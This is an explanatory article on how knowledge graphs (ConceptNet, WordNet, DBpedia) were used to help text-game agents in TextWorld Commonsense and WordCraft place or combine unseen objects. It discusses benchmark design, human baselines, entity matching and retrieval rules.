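# Using ConceptNet, WordNet and DBpedia to help language-based agents handle unfamiliar objects

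## Language-based agents, unseen objects and the three knowledge graphs

A language-based agent is a program that reads a text description of its situation and acts by choosing or writing a text command. Suppose an agent has practised tidying a kitchen in a series of text games and has learned to put apples in the refrigerator. In a new game, there is an orange on the table. The orange is an unseen object for this agent because none of its training games contained one. A person new to that kitchen would put the orange with the apples, or perhaps in a fruit bowl, without much thought, but the agent may well put it somewhere unsuitable, such as the cutlery drawer.

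Knowing where people usually keep oranges would help the agent. It might help just as much to know what an orange is, because if oranges and apples are both fruit, whatever the agent has learned about fruit applies to both. A knowledge graph stores facts like these as triples, each linking two items by a named relation. For example, (apple, AtLocation, refrigerator) uses a location relation, and (orange, IsA, fruit) uses a class relation. Following class relations upward from each object, through fruit and food to a very general root, produces a class tree.

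Between 2020 and 2024, researchers connected three public knowledge graphs, WordNet, ConceptNet and DBpedia, to small trained agents. They did much of the testing in games such as TextWorld Commonsense (TWC), where the agent tidies a house, and WordCraft, where it combines two items to make a goal item. Those agents began training with little or no knowledge of household objects, whereas the language models of 2026 start with a great deal, so the old scores are mainly of historical interest. Applying learned behaviour to a new object is still a problem.

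### How a text-game agent works

In *Enhancing Text-based Reinforcement Learning Agents with Commonsense Knowledge*, Murugesan, Atzeni and colleagues (2020) used TextWorld, a program that generates text games, to build a kitchen game with ten objects to put away and five distractors. The agent earns a point for each object it puts where it belongs, up to a maximum of ten.

At each step, the game prints a few lines of text, called the observation, which might mention a table, an apple on the table and a closed refrigerator. Researchers call such games partially observable because the observation covers only part of the game's state. In this example, it leaves out what is inside the refrigerator. The game also lists the commands it will accept at that moment, such as "take apple from table". The agent picks one, the state of the game changes, and the agent receives a new observation and a reward,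 which is often zero.

The agent aims to maximise the expected discounted sum of rewards, E[Σ γ^t r_t], where r_t is the reward at step t and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a point earned at step 0 counts in full and the same point at step 2 counts as 0.81, so the sum is smaller if the agent wanders about the kitchen with the apple before earning the point.

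The policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each command. In the agent that Murugesan and colleagues built, the policy is a neural network. It first replaces each word of the observation with a vector, which is a list of numbers. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, then compresses these word vectors into a single vector. Another recurrent network runs over the successive observations and produces a vector for the game so far, which partly makes up for what the latest observation leaves out. The policy converts each command on the list to a vector in much the same way. It then uses all these vectors to compute a score z_i for each command i, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), so that higher scores give higher probabilities and the probabilities add up to one.

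The agent is trained by trial and error, using a method called advantage actor-critic. Alongside its policy, it learns to estimate how much reward to expect from its present situation. When a command leads to more reward than the estimate, training shifts the network's weights to make that command more probable in that situation, and when it leads to less, training makes the command less probable. The resulting weights give "put apple in refrigerator" a high score when those words turn up, but the agent is never told that an apple is food.

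### Text embeddings, and why similar words can need different actions

Whether any of this carries over to the orange depends on how the network represents words. The crudest method gives every word its own position in a long list, with a 1 at that position and 0 everywhere else. Suppose the vocabulary is apple, knife and orange, and a policy scores "put this in the refrigerator" by multiplying each position by a learned weight. After training, the weight for apple might be 4 and the weight for knife −3. The orange position held a zero in every training game, so its weight never affected the score, and training left it at its starting value, say 0.1. The apple therefore scores 4 and the orange 0.1, because practice with apples doesn't change the weight for orange.

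A text embedding is a better representation. It is a list of numbers that stands for a word or passage, learned so that similar uses get similar numbers. Murugesan and colleagues took theirs from GloVe, which derives a vector for each word from counts of the words that occur near it in a large body of text. Apples and oranges both occur near "juice", "peel" and "tree", so their vectors are close together. Continuing with invented numbers, suppose apple is (0.9, 0.2), orange is (0.8, 0.3) and knife is (0.1, 0.9), and the learned weights are 4 and −3. The apple now scores 3.0, the orange 2.3 and the knife −2.3, so the agent puts the orange in the refrigerator without using a knowledge graph. Embeddings are a serious alternative to a graph, and anyone who claims that a graph helps has to compare it with an agent that already has good embeddings.

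The weakness of embeddings is that they reflect which words appear together in text rather than what people do with the objects. The words "fruit bowl" also occur near apples and juice. If their vector is (0.7, 0.4), the bowl scores 1.6 and goes into the refrigerator too, though it belongs in a cupboard. A dirty plate and a clean plate have almost the same description but need opposite treatment. GloVe also stores only one vector per spelling, so the fruit, the colour and the telephone company all share the vector for "orange". Modern language models remove most of that confusion by computing a new vector for each occurrence from the surrounding sentence. Numberbatch instead builds some of the graph into the vectors, using word embeddings adjusted so that words linked in ConceptNet lie closer together.

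### What the three graphs contain

WordNet is the oldest of the three. George Miller and colleagues at Princeton University began it in the 1980s as a dictionary arranged by meaning, and lexicographers wrote its entries by hand. Each node in WordNet is a synset, the set of words that share one meaning. For example, wordnet.dk, a site that displays WordNet data, shows the synset for the apple tree on its page *Malus pumila • apple • orchard apple tree*. The fruit has a separate synset.

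The important WordNet relation for agents is the hypernym, which links a synset to a more general one. Orange links to citrus, citrus to edible fruit, and so on up to "entity", the root for all nouns. WordNet also records parts and wholes, but it has no relation for where people keep things. Its hypernym links have no confidence values, so the user relies on the lexicographers, who were mostly careful.

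Princeton no longer develops the original WordNet. Volunteers and researchers continue it as Open English WordNet, which anyone can download, and name each edition after its year. The numbers that identify synsets can change between versions, so researchers need to know which version an experiment used to repeat it.

ConceptNet grew out of Open Mind Common Sense, a website the MIT Media Lab launched in 1999 where members of the public typed in things that everyone knows. More than 15,000 people contributed over a million English statements. Many of them filled in the blanks of sentence templates, and each template corresponded to a relation, so software could turn the sentences into triples fairly easily. The project later added material from Wiktionary, WordNet, DBpedia and an online word game. *A Data-Driven Study of Commonsense Knowledge using the ConceptNet Knowledge Base* (Shen and Kejriwal,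 2020) counted 49 relations in version 5.7. For household objects, AtLocation and IsA are the most useful relations, and UsedFor is noticeably less useful.

A node in ConceptNet can be almost any word or short phrase. The *en apple* entry lists twelve locations for an apple, including "fridge" and "refrigerator" as separate nodes, an orchard, a greengrocer, a toffee apple and "a horses mouth". Its list of what an apple is a type of includes fruit, "friut", "computer brand" and "84% water". This is the sort of thing people write when asked for facts about apples. Hardly any of it is false, but most of it is no use for tidying a kitchen.

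Murugesan and colleagues found that giving an agent commonsense knowledge often made it perform worse, which they attributed to the agent receiving too much of it. Even the graph for their one-room kitchen had more than twenty items and about as many relations.

Coverage is also thinner than the size of ConceptNet suggests. Shen and Kejriwal report 0.833 distinct items per triple, against 0.289 in a standard WordNet test set. Since each triple links two items, the average ConceptNet item appears in only about 2.4 triples, compared with about seven in the WordNet set. Part of the reason is that ConceptNet covers many languages. The most common relation in their sample of four million triples was RelatedTo, which accounted for over a million and links two items without specifying how they are related. A well-known object such as an apple has a long entry, but an unseen object may easily have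 only two or three facts.

Unlike the other two graphs, ConceptNet gives each triple a weight and a list of sources. For example, (food, AtLocation, the refrigerator) has seventeen contributors and a weight of 8.25. The statement that glasses are found in the cupboard also has seventeen contributors but a weight of 8.0, so the weight is not simply a count of contributors. Statements from a single person, such as that ripe oranges are orange coloured, get a weight of 1.0. The weight is best understood as a measure of agreement, not of whether a fact matters for the task at hand.

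ConceptNet 5.8 dates from May 2020, and the public site still serves it in 2026. Robyn Speer, who maintained the project at the company Luminoso, left in April 2021; Speer (2021), in *ConceptNet blog*, wrote that ConceptNet would continue and directed readers to a new site for updates. The entries list DBpedia data from 2015. The 2020 release updated the French and German Wiktionary data but not the English, because the format of English Wiktionary had changed and the project's software could no longer parse it. The age of the data matters little for facts such as where oranges are stored, but it matters more for newer objects such as smart speakers and air fryers.

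Each entry on the site links to an API, a service that programs can query directly. According to Speer, the site and the API together answered more than 250,000 queries a day in 2019. Speer also recalled that demanding queries had caused downtime in an earlier version. A training run that looks up objects repeatedly is safer with a local copy of the data.

DBpedia, which researchers in Berlin and Leipzig started in 2007, is a knowledge graph drawn from Wikipedia. Each node corresponds to a Wikipedia article, and software extracts facts mainly from the infobox, the panel of structured data beside the text. Volunteers maintain an ontology, a fixed hierarchy of classes and relations, and write rules that map each kind of infobox to a class. For instance, an article with a settlement infobox receives the type Settlement, which is a subClassOf PopulatedPlace, which is a subClassOf Place. These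 rules can't assign a class to an article without an infobox, which is a problem for household objects.

DBpedia's facts tend to be encyclopaedic. Shen and Kejriwal list capital, occupation, genre and leader among the relations that ConceptNet has taken from it. Murugesan and colleagues considered DBpedia for their kitchen setting but chose ConceptNet as the better fit. DBpedia doesn't weight each fact as ConceptNet does, though users can check a doubtful fact against the Wikipedia article. Its data is available as downloads and through a public query service, and new extractions from Wikipedia can keep it more current than ConceptNet.

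### Looking up the orange

The entries for "orange" are less helpful than those for "apple". Open English WordNet separates the colour from the fruit and gives the colour a noun synset (wordnet.dk's *orange • orangeness* page) and an adjective synset (wordnet.dk's *orange • orangish* page). ConceptNet has a node for the plain word and others for particular senses, such as *en orange (n, food)*, which comes from a multilingual version of WordNet. DICE, a collection from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics that scores everyday statements for plausibility, reproduces facts from ConceptNet for the plain word.

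| Graph and node | What an orange is | Where people keep it |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet, colour senses (wordnet.dk) | a colour or pigment between red and yellow | no such relation |
| ConceptNet, plain word (ConceptNet, DICE) | a colour, with weight 6.0 | "in florida" |
| ConceptNet, food sense (ConceptNet) | a citrus | nothing listed |
| DBpedia, colour article (ConceptNet, which links to it) | the subject of the article "Orange (colour)" | no relation for household storage |

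A designer who looked up "orange" and trusted the highest-weighted triples could end up telling the agent that the object on the table is a colour and belongs in Florida. DICE gives the Florida statement a plausibility of only 0.08, which seems too low in general but about right for an agent working in a kitchen.

The food sense has no location of its own, but it leads to citrus, and WordNet's hypernyms continue from there to edible fruit and eventually to food. ConceptNet's *en food* entry does have locations, and the refrigerator is listed first. Together, the two kinds of relation can therefore supply a location for this object that neither supplies alone, provided that someone connects WordNet's separate senses to the plain word "food" that the public typed in.

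The answer is still rough. The same entry also places food on a table and in the oven, and ConceptNet gives the oven a weight of 6.63. ConceptNet's *en refrigerator* entry lists butter, milk and lettuce among the contents, but also bread, which many people keep elsewhere, and a wiener dog. An agent that inherits every location of food will have both the refrigerator and the oven as options for the orange.

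## Building a test with objects the agent has never seen

ConceptNet doesn't show whether an orange belongs in the refrigerator or the oven, so the test's designer has to decide beforehand which answers earn a point. A good score means little if the designer chose those answers poorly.

The ten-object kitchen game was a reasonable way to find out whether a graph speeds up learning, but it is weak evidence about how agents handle unseen objects. Murugesan, Atzeni and colleagues (2020) explain in *Text-based RL Agents with Commonsense Knowledge* that an expert wrote the game using information directly from ConceptNet. The apple belongs in the refrigerator because a ConceptNet triple links the two, so an agent with access to ConceptNet can look up the facts behind the scoring. The agents also practised and were scored in the same kitchen, so they never had to deal with an unseen object.

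A fairer test keeps some objects out of training. Its correct answers come from a source other than the graph, and ordinary people agree with them. People also need to play it, because without their results we can't tell whether a score of 0.8 is poor or close to the best possible. TWC and WordCraft, both released in 2020, meet these conditions to different degrees.

### Where the right answers in TWC come from

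Murugesan and colleagues didn't want TWC to favour any existing knowledge graph, so they started from four websites that teach English vocabulary: the 7ESL picture dictionary and pages from the British Council, English at Home and ESOL Courses. They used these to compile by hand a list of household objects, with one or more sensible places for each. An entry has the form (object, room, location), as in (apple, kitchen, refrigerator). They call this a goal triple, although it lacks the named relation that a knowledge-graph triple has.

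The list covers 8 rooms, 190 objects and 56 supporters and containers. A supporter, such as a dining table, holds things on top, and a container, such as a wardrobe, holds them inside. Adding adjectives by hand turned the 190 objects into 872, including "dirty plate" and "clean red dress".

The vocabulary sites and ConceptNet describe the same sort of home, so some overlap is inevitable, but only 12.2% of the object-location pairs match a single ConceptNet triple. A bigger limitation is that the sites teach language learners common words, and GloVe has a good vector for nearly all of them. The unseen objects are new to the agent's games but not obscure, so the agent may do worse with something like an air fryer than with plates and skirts.

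Ten annotators checked the list. Each rated 70 goal triples from a pool of 205, with at least three people rating each triple, and 669 of the 700 ratings (96%) accepted the location as reasonable. Each annotator also rated 30 triples with a supposedly wrong location, from a pool of 97, and 253 of those 300 ratings (84%) rejected it. Murugesan and colleagues chose fairly plausible wrong locations, ones whose GloVe vectors were close to that of the right location, so the 47 ratings that accepted a wrong location probably overstate how often a random piece of furniture would seem acceptable. Even so, a sensible player will sometimes put an object in a reasonable place and get no point for it.

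The annotators' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.74. Alpha is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is how often two people disagree about the same triple and D_e is how often they would disagree if all the ratings were randomly reassigned. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Of the 1,000 ratings, 716 were acceptances and 284 were rejections, so D_e is about 2 × 0.716 × 0.284, or 0.41. An alpha of 0.74 then implies that two annotators disagreed about 0.26 × 0.41 of the time, or 11%. Murugesan and colleagues call this strong agreement. Krippendorff's rule of thumb is stricter, with a threshold of 0.8 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones. But people keep their belongings in different places, so 11% seems about as low as anyone could expect.

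### Splitting the objects

The training games use two thirds of the 190 objects, or about 127, and the unseen-object test uses the rest. A second test set puts the training objects in new games. An agent that fails only the unseen-object test has trouble carrying its behaviour over to new objects, while one that fails both tests may not have learned to play. The split applies to the 190 objects rather than the 872 versions with adjectives, because otherwise an agent could train with a clean red dress and then be tested on a clean blue one as if it were an unseen object.

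The games have three levels of difficulty. An easy game has one room and one object, a medium game has one room and two or three objects, and a hard game has six or seven objects in one or two rooms. In medium and hard games, the agent may already be carrying some of the objects at the start. Scoring works as in the kitchen game, with no points for picking up an object, and the agent has at most 50 steps.

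IBM's *TextWorld Commonsense (TWC)* code repository contains only 45 of these games, with five per level for training and five per level for each of the two test sets. The easy unseen-object test therefore involves at most five objects, and failing with one lowers the agent's average normalised score by 0.2. The five easy training games also involve at most five objects, which is too few for an agent to learn anything general about clothes or food. For this reason, Höpner, Tiddi and van Hoof (2022), in *Leveraging class abstraction for commonsense reinforcement learning via residual policy gradient methods*, raised the number of training games from 5 to 90 and used many objects of each class.

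Jansen and Côté (2022) rebuilt TWC in TextWorldExpress, a much faster simulator that can generate thousands of variations. They use separate lists of objects for training, development and testing, so researchers can adjust an agent on the development games without looking at the test objects. Each set also has its own block of random seeds, the numbers that determine how the simulator lays out a game. IBM archived its TWC repository in July 2024, so the newer version is the easier starting point. Good embeddings are sometimes enough to handle the unseen objects, so Jansen and Côté overstate the case when they write that the separate lists force an agent to rely on an external knowledge base.

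### A pair of dirty underpants

One of the easy games takes place in a laundry room with a washing machine, a clothes drier, a suspended shelf, a bench and a work table. A pair of dirty gray underpants is on the work table. The best solution is to take the underpants from the table and then insert them into the washing machine. The second step earns the only point.

The word "dirty" determines the answer. As Murugesan and colleagues point out, the drier could have been a sensible place for gray underpants that weren't dirty. In one of the hard games, a clean pot belongs in the kitchen cupboard and a dirty pot belongs in the dishwasher. An agent that drops the adjective and looks up "pot" gets the same list of locations for both. If it keeps the adjective, it probably won't find an entry, since few people would think to add the location of dirty gray underpants to ConceptNet. It has to combine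 several facts instead: underpants are clothes, dirty clothes need washing, and a washing machine washes clothes.

### Why steps and score belong together

Suppose an agent knows nothing about laundry but never tries the same place twice. It takes the underpants, puts them in the drier, gets no point, takes them out again, tries the shelf, and so on. Each mistake adds two steps. Apart from the work table, there are four places to try, so the agent makes at most three mistakes and finishes within eight steps. Its normalised score is 1.0, the same as that of an agent that goes straight to the washing machine, so the two differ only in the number of steps they take.

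The number of steps is not enough on its own either, because a game ends early only when every object is in place. An agent that places six of seven objects uses all 50 steps, just like an agent that places none.

An agent can take fewer steps on average than another and still have a lower average score. For example, in two hard games with seven objects each, one agent might complete the first game in 30 steps and place nothing in the second, for an average of 40 steps and a score of 0.5. Another might place four objects in each game, for an average of 50 steps and a score of 0.57. In IBM's sample results for the hard level, an agent with ConceptNet also took fewer steps than a text-only agent (43 against 49) but had a lower score (0.45 against 0.54).

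### How well people do at TWC

Sixteen people played 30 of the games, for a total of 104 plays, with at least three people on each game. They saw the same text as the agents and picked from a drop-down list of every command possible at that moment. They kept going until every object was in place, which guaranteed them a normalised score of 1.0. The number of steps they took is more informative, and Murugesan and colleagues compare it with the fewest steps needed.

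| Level | Training objects: fewest steps | Training objects: people | Unseen objects: fewest steps | Unseen objects: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2.00 | 2.12 | 2.00 | 2.24 |
| Medium | 3.60 | 5.33 | 4.40 | 4.40 |
| Hard | 15.00 | 15.00 | 14.60 | 17.67 |

People find these games easy. The exact matches with the minimum are a bit odd, though, because the players' results varied more than the minimum did. Either some players beat the supposed minimum or more people played the shorter games. Murugesan and colleagues calculated the minimum from the number of objects and rooms, so it may not be exact.

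None of the objects is new to a person, so any difference in people's results between the two sets must come from something other than novelty. On the hard level, people took almost three more steps with the "unseen" objects, even though the minimum number of steps was slightly lower. Those games may be harder, so part of any drop in an agent's performance on them may not be due to unseen objects. With only five games in each set, it's difficult to be sure.

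### WordCraft

*WordCraft* (Jiang, Luketina and colleagues, 2020) adapts Little Alchemy 2, an online game in which players combine items to discover new ones. It has 700 items and 3,417 valid recipes, and it breaks the game into small, separate tasks. In each task, the agent sees a goal item and a table of items to choose from. If the goal is an airplane, the table might hold a bird, some metal and a few distractors, which are items the recipe doesn't need. If the agent picks the bird and then the metal, it makes the airplane and the task ends. Researchers can make the tasks harder by adding distractors or by requiring the agent to make intermediate items first.

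An agent cannot try everything, because Jiang and colleagues deliberately kept the number of steps low. In the simplest interactive tasks, their code allows one attempt by default. An agent that picks two items at random finds the right pair 2 times in 9 when the table holds three items (one distractor), and 2 times in 100 when it holds ten (eight distractors). The success rate is therefore a fair summary without a separate count of steps.

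Jiang and colleagues used 80% of WordCraft's recipes for training and 20%, or about 683, for testing. Many items have more than one recipe. An airplane, for example, can be made from a bird and metal or from a bird and steel. If the first recipe is in the training set and the second is in the test set, the agent only has to treat steel like metal. A researcher can instead hold out goals, so that no training task asks for an airplane. This is usually a harder test, but the airplane may still have appeared in training as an ingredient or a distractor. To test the agent on an object it has never seen, a researcher would have to remove that object from the training tasks entirely.

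The size of the training set can also change which method looks best. When Höpner and colleagues trained on 10% of the goals instead of the usual 80%, the agent with GloVe embeddings fell behind the agents that used class relations, which it had beaten at 80%. Anyone using the WordCraft code should set the training share explicitly, since the default puts every goal in the training set. They should also save the split so that others can repeat the experiment.

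### Places and associations

TWC mostly rewards an agent for knowing where things belong, and objects of the same kind often belong in the same place. Most dirty clothes go in the washing machine, so an agent that recognises an unseen garment as clothing has a good idea of where to put it.

WordCraft is much less regular. Höpner and colleagues found that its recipes rarely follow any rule about classes. A unicorn and the ocean make a narwhal, and a human and a Christmas tree make Santa. Knowing that a narwhal is a kind of whale helps much less than associating narwhals with horns and the sea. There are exceptions, such as the airplane, which is made from a bird and something close to a machine. A method based on class relations that does badly in WordCraft may still be good for tidying a house. A method that does well in WordCraft by using loose associations may tidy badly, for example by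 putting a fruit bowl in the refrigerator.

The human baseline for WordCraft is weak. Jiang and colleagues tested one person with one distractor and a different person with eight, giving each 40 practice tasks and 40 test tasks. To their surprise, the extra distractors made no significant difference. This could easily be an accident of who took part. Scores also vary by chance, and a person who gets 70% of such tasks right in the long run could score from about 56% to 84% on a set of 40.

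There is far more data on the original game. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29,493 players, who had found 51 of the 720 items on average after 158 attempts. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs work, or about one in 75, and simulated players that chose at random did worse than people. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) compared language models against the same data. The data isn't a direct baseline for WordCraft, because the players had no set goal and could play for as long as they liked.

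One person designed all the combinations in Little Alchemy 2, but Brändle and colleagues report that players generally share that person's associations. They also ran an experiment with two smaller games that had identical combinations, one with ordinary names and pictures and the other with scrambled pictures and nonsense names such as "Vode" and "Nide". People found 89 items on average in the ordinary game and 28 in the scrambled one. Some of that gap came from persistence, since people made about three times as many attempts in the ordinary game, but the meanings evidently helped.

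Researchers can do much the same to an agent. Jiang and colleagues included an option that shuffles the GloVe vectors among the words, so that "bird" might get the vector for "flour". An agent that does just as well after the shuffle isn't using what the words mean.

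## Extracting object relations from a graph

In one of TWC's hard games, a wet white jumper is on a patio chair in the backyard, and the agent earns a point for putting it on the clothesline. Before a knowledge graph can help, a program has to find the jumper in the game's text, match it to a node, choose the right meaning, fetch the relations that might matter and discard the useless ones. If one of these steps goes wrong, the game doesn't report an error. The agent receives poor facts and scores somewhat worse, and the designer may well blame the neural network rather than the faulty step.

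### Finding the objects

Murugesan and colleagues used spaCy, a language-processing library, to pick out the noun chunks in each observation. A noun chunk is a noun with the words attached to it, such as "a wet white jumper". Their program adds new chunks to a list as the agent explores. Höpner and colleagues instead played games at random beforehand and collected every noun in the text. Those games have to include some that contain the unseen objects, because the training games don't mention them.

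Both methods also pick up nouns that aren't objects. TextWorld adds remarks such as "What a horrible day!" to its room descriptions, so "day" can end up on the list of objects. The problem is worse in text adventures written for human players. *Affordance Extraction with an External Knowledge Database for Text-Based Simulated Environments* (Gelhausen, Fischer and Peters, 2022) points out that a program like this will treat a boat in a painting as a boat in the room. It may also confuse "open window" as a description with "open window" as a command. TextWorld can supply its own list of objects, which avoids the problem but gives the agent help that a human player doesn't get.

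### Matching names to nodes

Murugesan and colleagues compared each noun chunk with the names of all ConceptNet nodes and kept the longest match, so that "hat rack" doesn't match "hat". Their method presumably matches the wet white jumper to "jumper", which causes the same problem as with the clean and dirty pots, though the agent can still read "wet" in the observation. Gelhausen and colleagues also dropped adjectives, since ConceptNet lists objects without them.

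Plurals cause a less obvious problem. ConceptNet's *en cap* entry gives one location for a cap, a suitcase, while its *en caps* entry gives two different ones, a drawer and a sporting goods store. A program that reduces every noun to the singular never finds the drawer. ConceptNet links the two entries as forms of the same word, so the program can look up both and combine the results.

This scattering of facts is typical of ConceptNet. According to *Commonsense Knowledge in Word Associations and ConceptNet* (2021), the graph has a huge number of nodes and too few links between them because its node names are free text.

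In TWC, 85.9% of the distinct entities match exactly one ConceptNet node, which is high, probably because the objects came from vocabulary lists for language learners. Gelhausen and colleagues worked with a wider range of games and found that many of the objects had no entry. An agent that finds no entry has to rely on the text alone. A match to the wrong entry can do more harm because it gives the agent false information about the object. Some of the matches in TWC could still be wrong, since the 85.9% is based on matching names and a single name can have several meanings.

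### Eight meanings of "jumper"

WordNet has eight noun synsets for "jumper". They cover a person who jumps, an athlete, a sweater, a child's coverall, a small electrical connector, a workman's jacket, a sleeveless dress and a shot in basketball. Höpner and colleagues took the first synset that their software returned for each object. If the software returns them in the order above, this method would classify the wet white jumper as a person.

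ConceptNet puts all these meanings of "jumper" into one node for the plain word. Its *en jumper* entry lists a jumper as a type of person, basketball shot, dress, jacket, coverall and connection, and gives no location. ConceptNet also has nodes for particular senses. The *en jumper (n, artifact)* node excludes the athlete, but its synonyms still include sweater, pinafore and a Finnish word for a connecting wire.

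Following the synonym link to "sweater" gives much better classes. ConceptNet lists a sweater as a garment, a piece of clothing and an article of clothing, which are three separate nodes for the same class. It still gives no place to keep a sweater. It also lists a wiener dog among the things found at a sweater, as it did for the refrigerator.

ConceptNet's entry for "jumper" has no link to DBpedia, so the program has to search DBpedia by name. Wikipedia handles ambiguous names with disambiguation pages, which list the articles a reader might want. Humphreys (2007) noted on DBpedia's mailing list that DBpedia treated these pages like any other article. A program that lands on one still has to choose among the word's possible meanings. Existing links can also be wrong; for example, ConceptNet links "cap" to the DBpedia article "Cap (sport)", which is about a player's appearances for a national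 team.

Höpner and colleagues acknowledge that better ways of choosing a synset exist. For a game with about 150 objects, a person could check every choice in an afternoon. This check is worth doing even in a study of automatic extraction, because it shows how many of the agent's errors came from choosing the wrong synset.

### Three rules for fetching locations

Murugesan and colleagues tried three automatic rules for deciding which ConceptNet links to give the agent.

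- **Direct connections** keeps every link between two things that the agent has come across so far.
- **Contextual direct connections** keeps only the links between an object and a possible container.
- **Neighbourhood** also adds everything that ConceptNet links to those things, whether or not it appears in the game.

For the contextual rule, the program has to distinguish objects from containers without labels. It treats whatever the agent is carrying as an object and everything else as a container. This is crude, since a spoon on the barbecue counts as a container, but it suits the task because the agent mainly has to find where to put things it has already picked up.

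In the laundry room, the dirty underpants and five pieces of furniture form 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs to check for a direct link. Once the agent is carrying the underpants, the contextual rule checks only the five pairs that include them. It ignores any link between the washing machine and the drier, which wouldn't help the agent decide where to put the underpants.

Murugesan and colleagues compared the rules on the medium training games, and the contextual rule worked best, with a particularly clear advantage over direct connections. It keeps only some of the links available under the direct rule, so the improvement over that rule must have come from leaving out distracting links. The comparison used only three runs per rule and no unseen objects, so it is better evidence about learning speed than about handling them.

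The timing of the information also matters. In the ten-object kitchen game, Murugesan and colleagues gave one agent all the links at the start and another only the links for things it had already come across. The second agent did better than both the first and an agent without a graph.

They also built a graph by hand. For each object, they took the shortest ConceptNet paths to its correct location, searching up to two links out from each end, then pruned the graph because it was very large even for easy games. On medium games with unseen objects, the agent with this graph averaged a normalised score of 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the contextual rule and 0.52 for a similar agent that used only text. On hard games with unseen objects, all three scored between 0.26 and 0.28.

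The people who made the hand-picked graph knew which locations earned points, so it is not a fair comparison. It is more useful as a rough estimate of what better retrieval could achieve, although Murugesan and colleagues warn that it contains mistakes and may lack useful facts. Höpner and colleagues are more critical of this work and conclude that ConceptNet helped only when someone tailored the knowledge to the game. That seems about right for unseen objects in medium games, since the automatic rule's gain of 0.04 is small compared with the variation between runs.

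### From the cap to the hat rack

The automatic rules that keep only direct links miss most of TWC's correct object-location pairs, because only 12.2% of those pairs match a single triple. Murugesan and colleagues found that 42.7% of the correct locations are within two links of the object and 66.1% are within three. The remaining third are further away or not connected.

A brown cap in one of the medium games is an example of a three-link case. It belongs on the hat rack, and Murugesan and colleagues give this path:

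cap → RelatedTo → head → RelatedTo → hat → AtLocation → hat rack

The last link is sound, and ConceptNet's *en hat rack* entry still includes it. The same entry also places an entrance hall at a hat rack, presumably because the relation was reversed. The first two links are the problem, because a head is related to many things, such as hair and pillows. Someone who already knows the answer can pick out the path through "hat", but a program starting from "cap" has no good reason to prefer it.

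The number of candidates also grows quickly with each extra link. If every node had 50 neighbours, an agent could reach up to 50 nodes with one link, 2,500 with two and 125,000 with three. Many nodes have fewer neighbours, but common household words can have more. The entry for "cap" displays twenty types of cap, twenty synonyms and twenty related terms, and each full list is longer.

Most of the extra links are vague. The sample that Shen and Kejriwal studied has only 4,497 AtLocation triples, fewer than one for every 300 RelatedTo triples. The ratio is probably less extreme for household words in English, but a program that follows every kind of link will still spend most of its time on RelatedTo links.

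Even chains of more specific relations are unreliable. *Commonsense Reasoning and Large Network Analysis* (2013) counted how often two chained links in ConceptNet 4, an older version, came with a third link that joined their ends directly. When one thing was near a second and the second was part of a third, ConceptNet also had a location relation between the first and the third in 415 of 4,252 cases, or just under 10%. For two "near" links in a row, the figure was 8%. These percentages underestimate how often such relations are true, because ConceptNet leaves out many true facts, but they offer little support for inferring locations from chains.

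Many researchers avoid this problem by using only single links, and others choose paths with rules of thumb, according to *Predicting ConceptNet Path Quality Using Crowdsourced Assessments of Naturalness* (2019). That paper instead trained a neural network to predict path quality from people's judgments of how natural various paths seemed. However, a natural path, such as the one from cap to head to hair, isn't necessarily useful to an agent.

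Another option is to remove RelatedTo altogether. *Similarity-weighted Construction of Contextualized Commonsense Knowledge Graphs for Knowledge-intense Argumentation Tasks* (2023) did this when building small ConceptNet graphs for analysing written arguments, and pruned the graphs as well. Even so, ConceptNet had so little on some topics that different arguments produced similar graphs, and words with several meanings still caused confusion.

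In TWC, removing RelatedTo would cut the path from the cap to the hat rack, but a class relation can replace the vague part. ConceptNet lists a cap as a type of headdress, a hat is also a headdress, and hats go on hat racks. This path is no shorter, but each link has a definite meaning, and the same reasoning would work for a beret.

### Filtering out bad and useless facts

Most of ConceptNet's location triples are true. *COMET-ATOMIC 2020* (2020), which introduced a new commonsense graph, reports a test in which three crowdworkers rated each triple drawn from ConceptNet and other graphs. They accepted 89.4% of the AtLocation triples, compared with 96.3% for UsedFor, 71.9% for PartOf and 88.6% for the commonsense part of ConceptNet as a whole. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 160 triples per relation, which would give the location figure a margin of error of about five percentage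 points.

The test was fairly lenient because a triple passed if most raters thought it was at least sometimes true. A triple that places food in the oven could pass, for example. An agent needs to know where people normally put things away, so the share of location triples that would help it is certainly lower than 89.4%. The raters didn't judge IsA triples, so the overall figure doesn't measure the accuracy of class relations.

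The simplest filter is ConceptNet's own weight. In a pilot test for *COMET-ATOMIC 2020*, triples with a weight of 0.5 or less were unreliable, and the paper's graph leaves them out, along with geographical facts such as that Shenzhen is in China. The cleaned graph has 20,221 location triples, and crowdworkers accepted 92.3% of those they rated. That rate is only slightly better than the original's, but using the cleaned graph saves a designer some work.

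A plausibility score can catch errors that a weight misses. DICE, produced by the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, gives 0.18 to ConceptNet's claim that a "hangar" is in a closet and 0.61 to the same claim about a "hanger". A cut-off between the two would remove the spelling mistake. But automatic scoring can also introduce errors. On the institute's *cap* page, the two highest-ranked parent classes are "proposal" and "legislation", presumably because politicians talk about spending caps.

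Neither filter removes many facts that are true but useless. ConceptNet's *en neckwear* entry places neckwear in a closet, a tie store, a jewelry store and the men's department of Bloomingdale's. For an agent tidying a bedroom, the best filter keeps only the places that are in the game. The direct and contextual rules do this automatically, which probably makes up for some of their poor coverage.

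### Extracting possible actions

Besides locations, an agent could use affordances, the actions that an object makes possible. Gelhausen and colleagues tried to extract these from ConceptNet. They turned (door, ReceivesAction, opened) into the command "open door". If a knife and a tomato were both present, they turned the fact that a knife is used for slicing into "slice tomato with knife". They compared the results with the commands each game would accept.

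| Games | Commands generated | Accepted by the game | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 text adventures | 12,949 | 52 | 0.4% |
| The same, with "take" added for every object | 17,743 | 149 | 0.8% |
| 333 TextWorld games | 5,143 | 330 | 6.4% |
| The same, with "take" added for every object | 7,726 | 438 | 5.7% |

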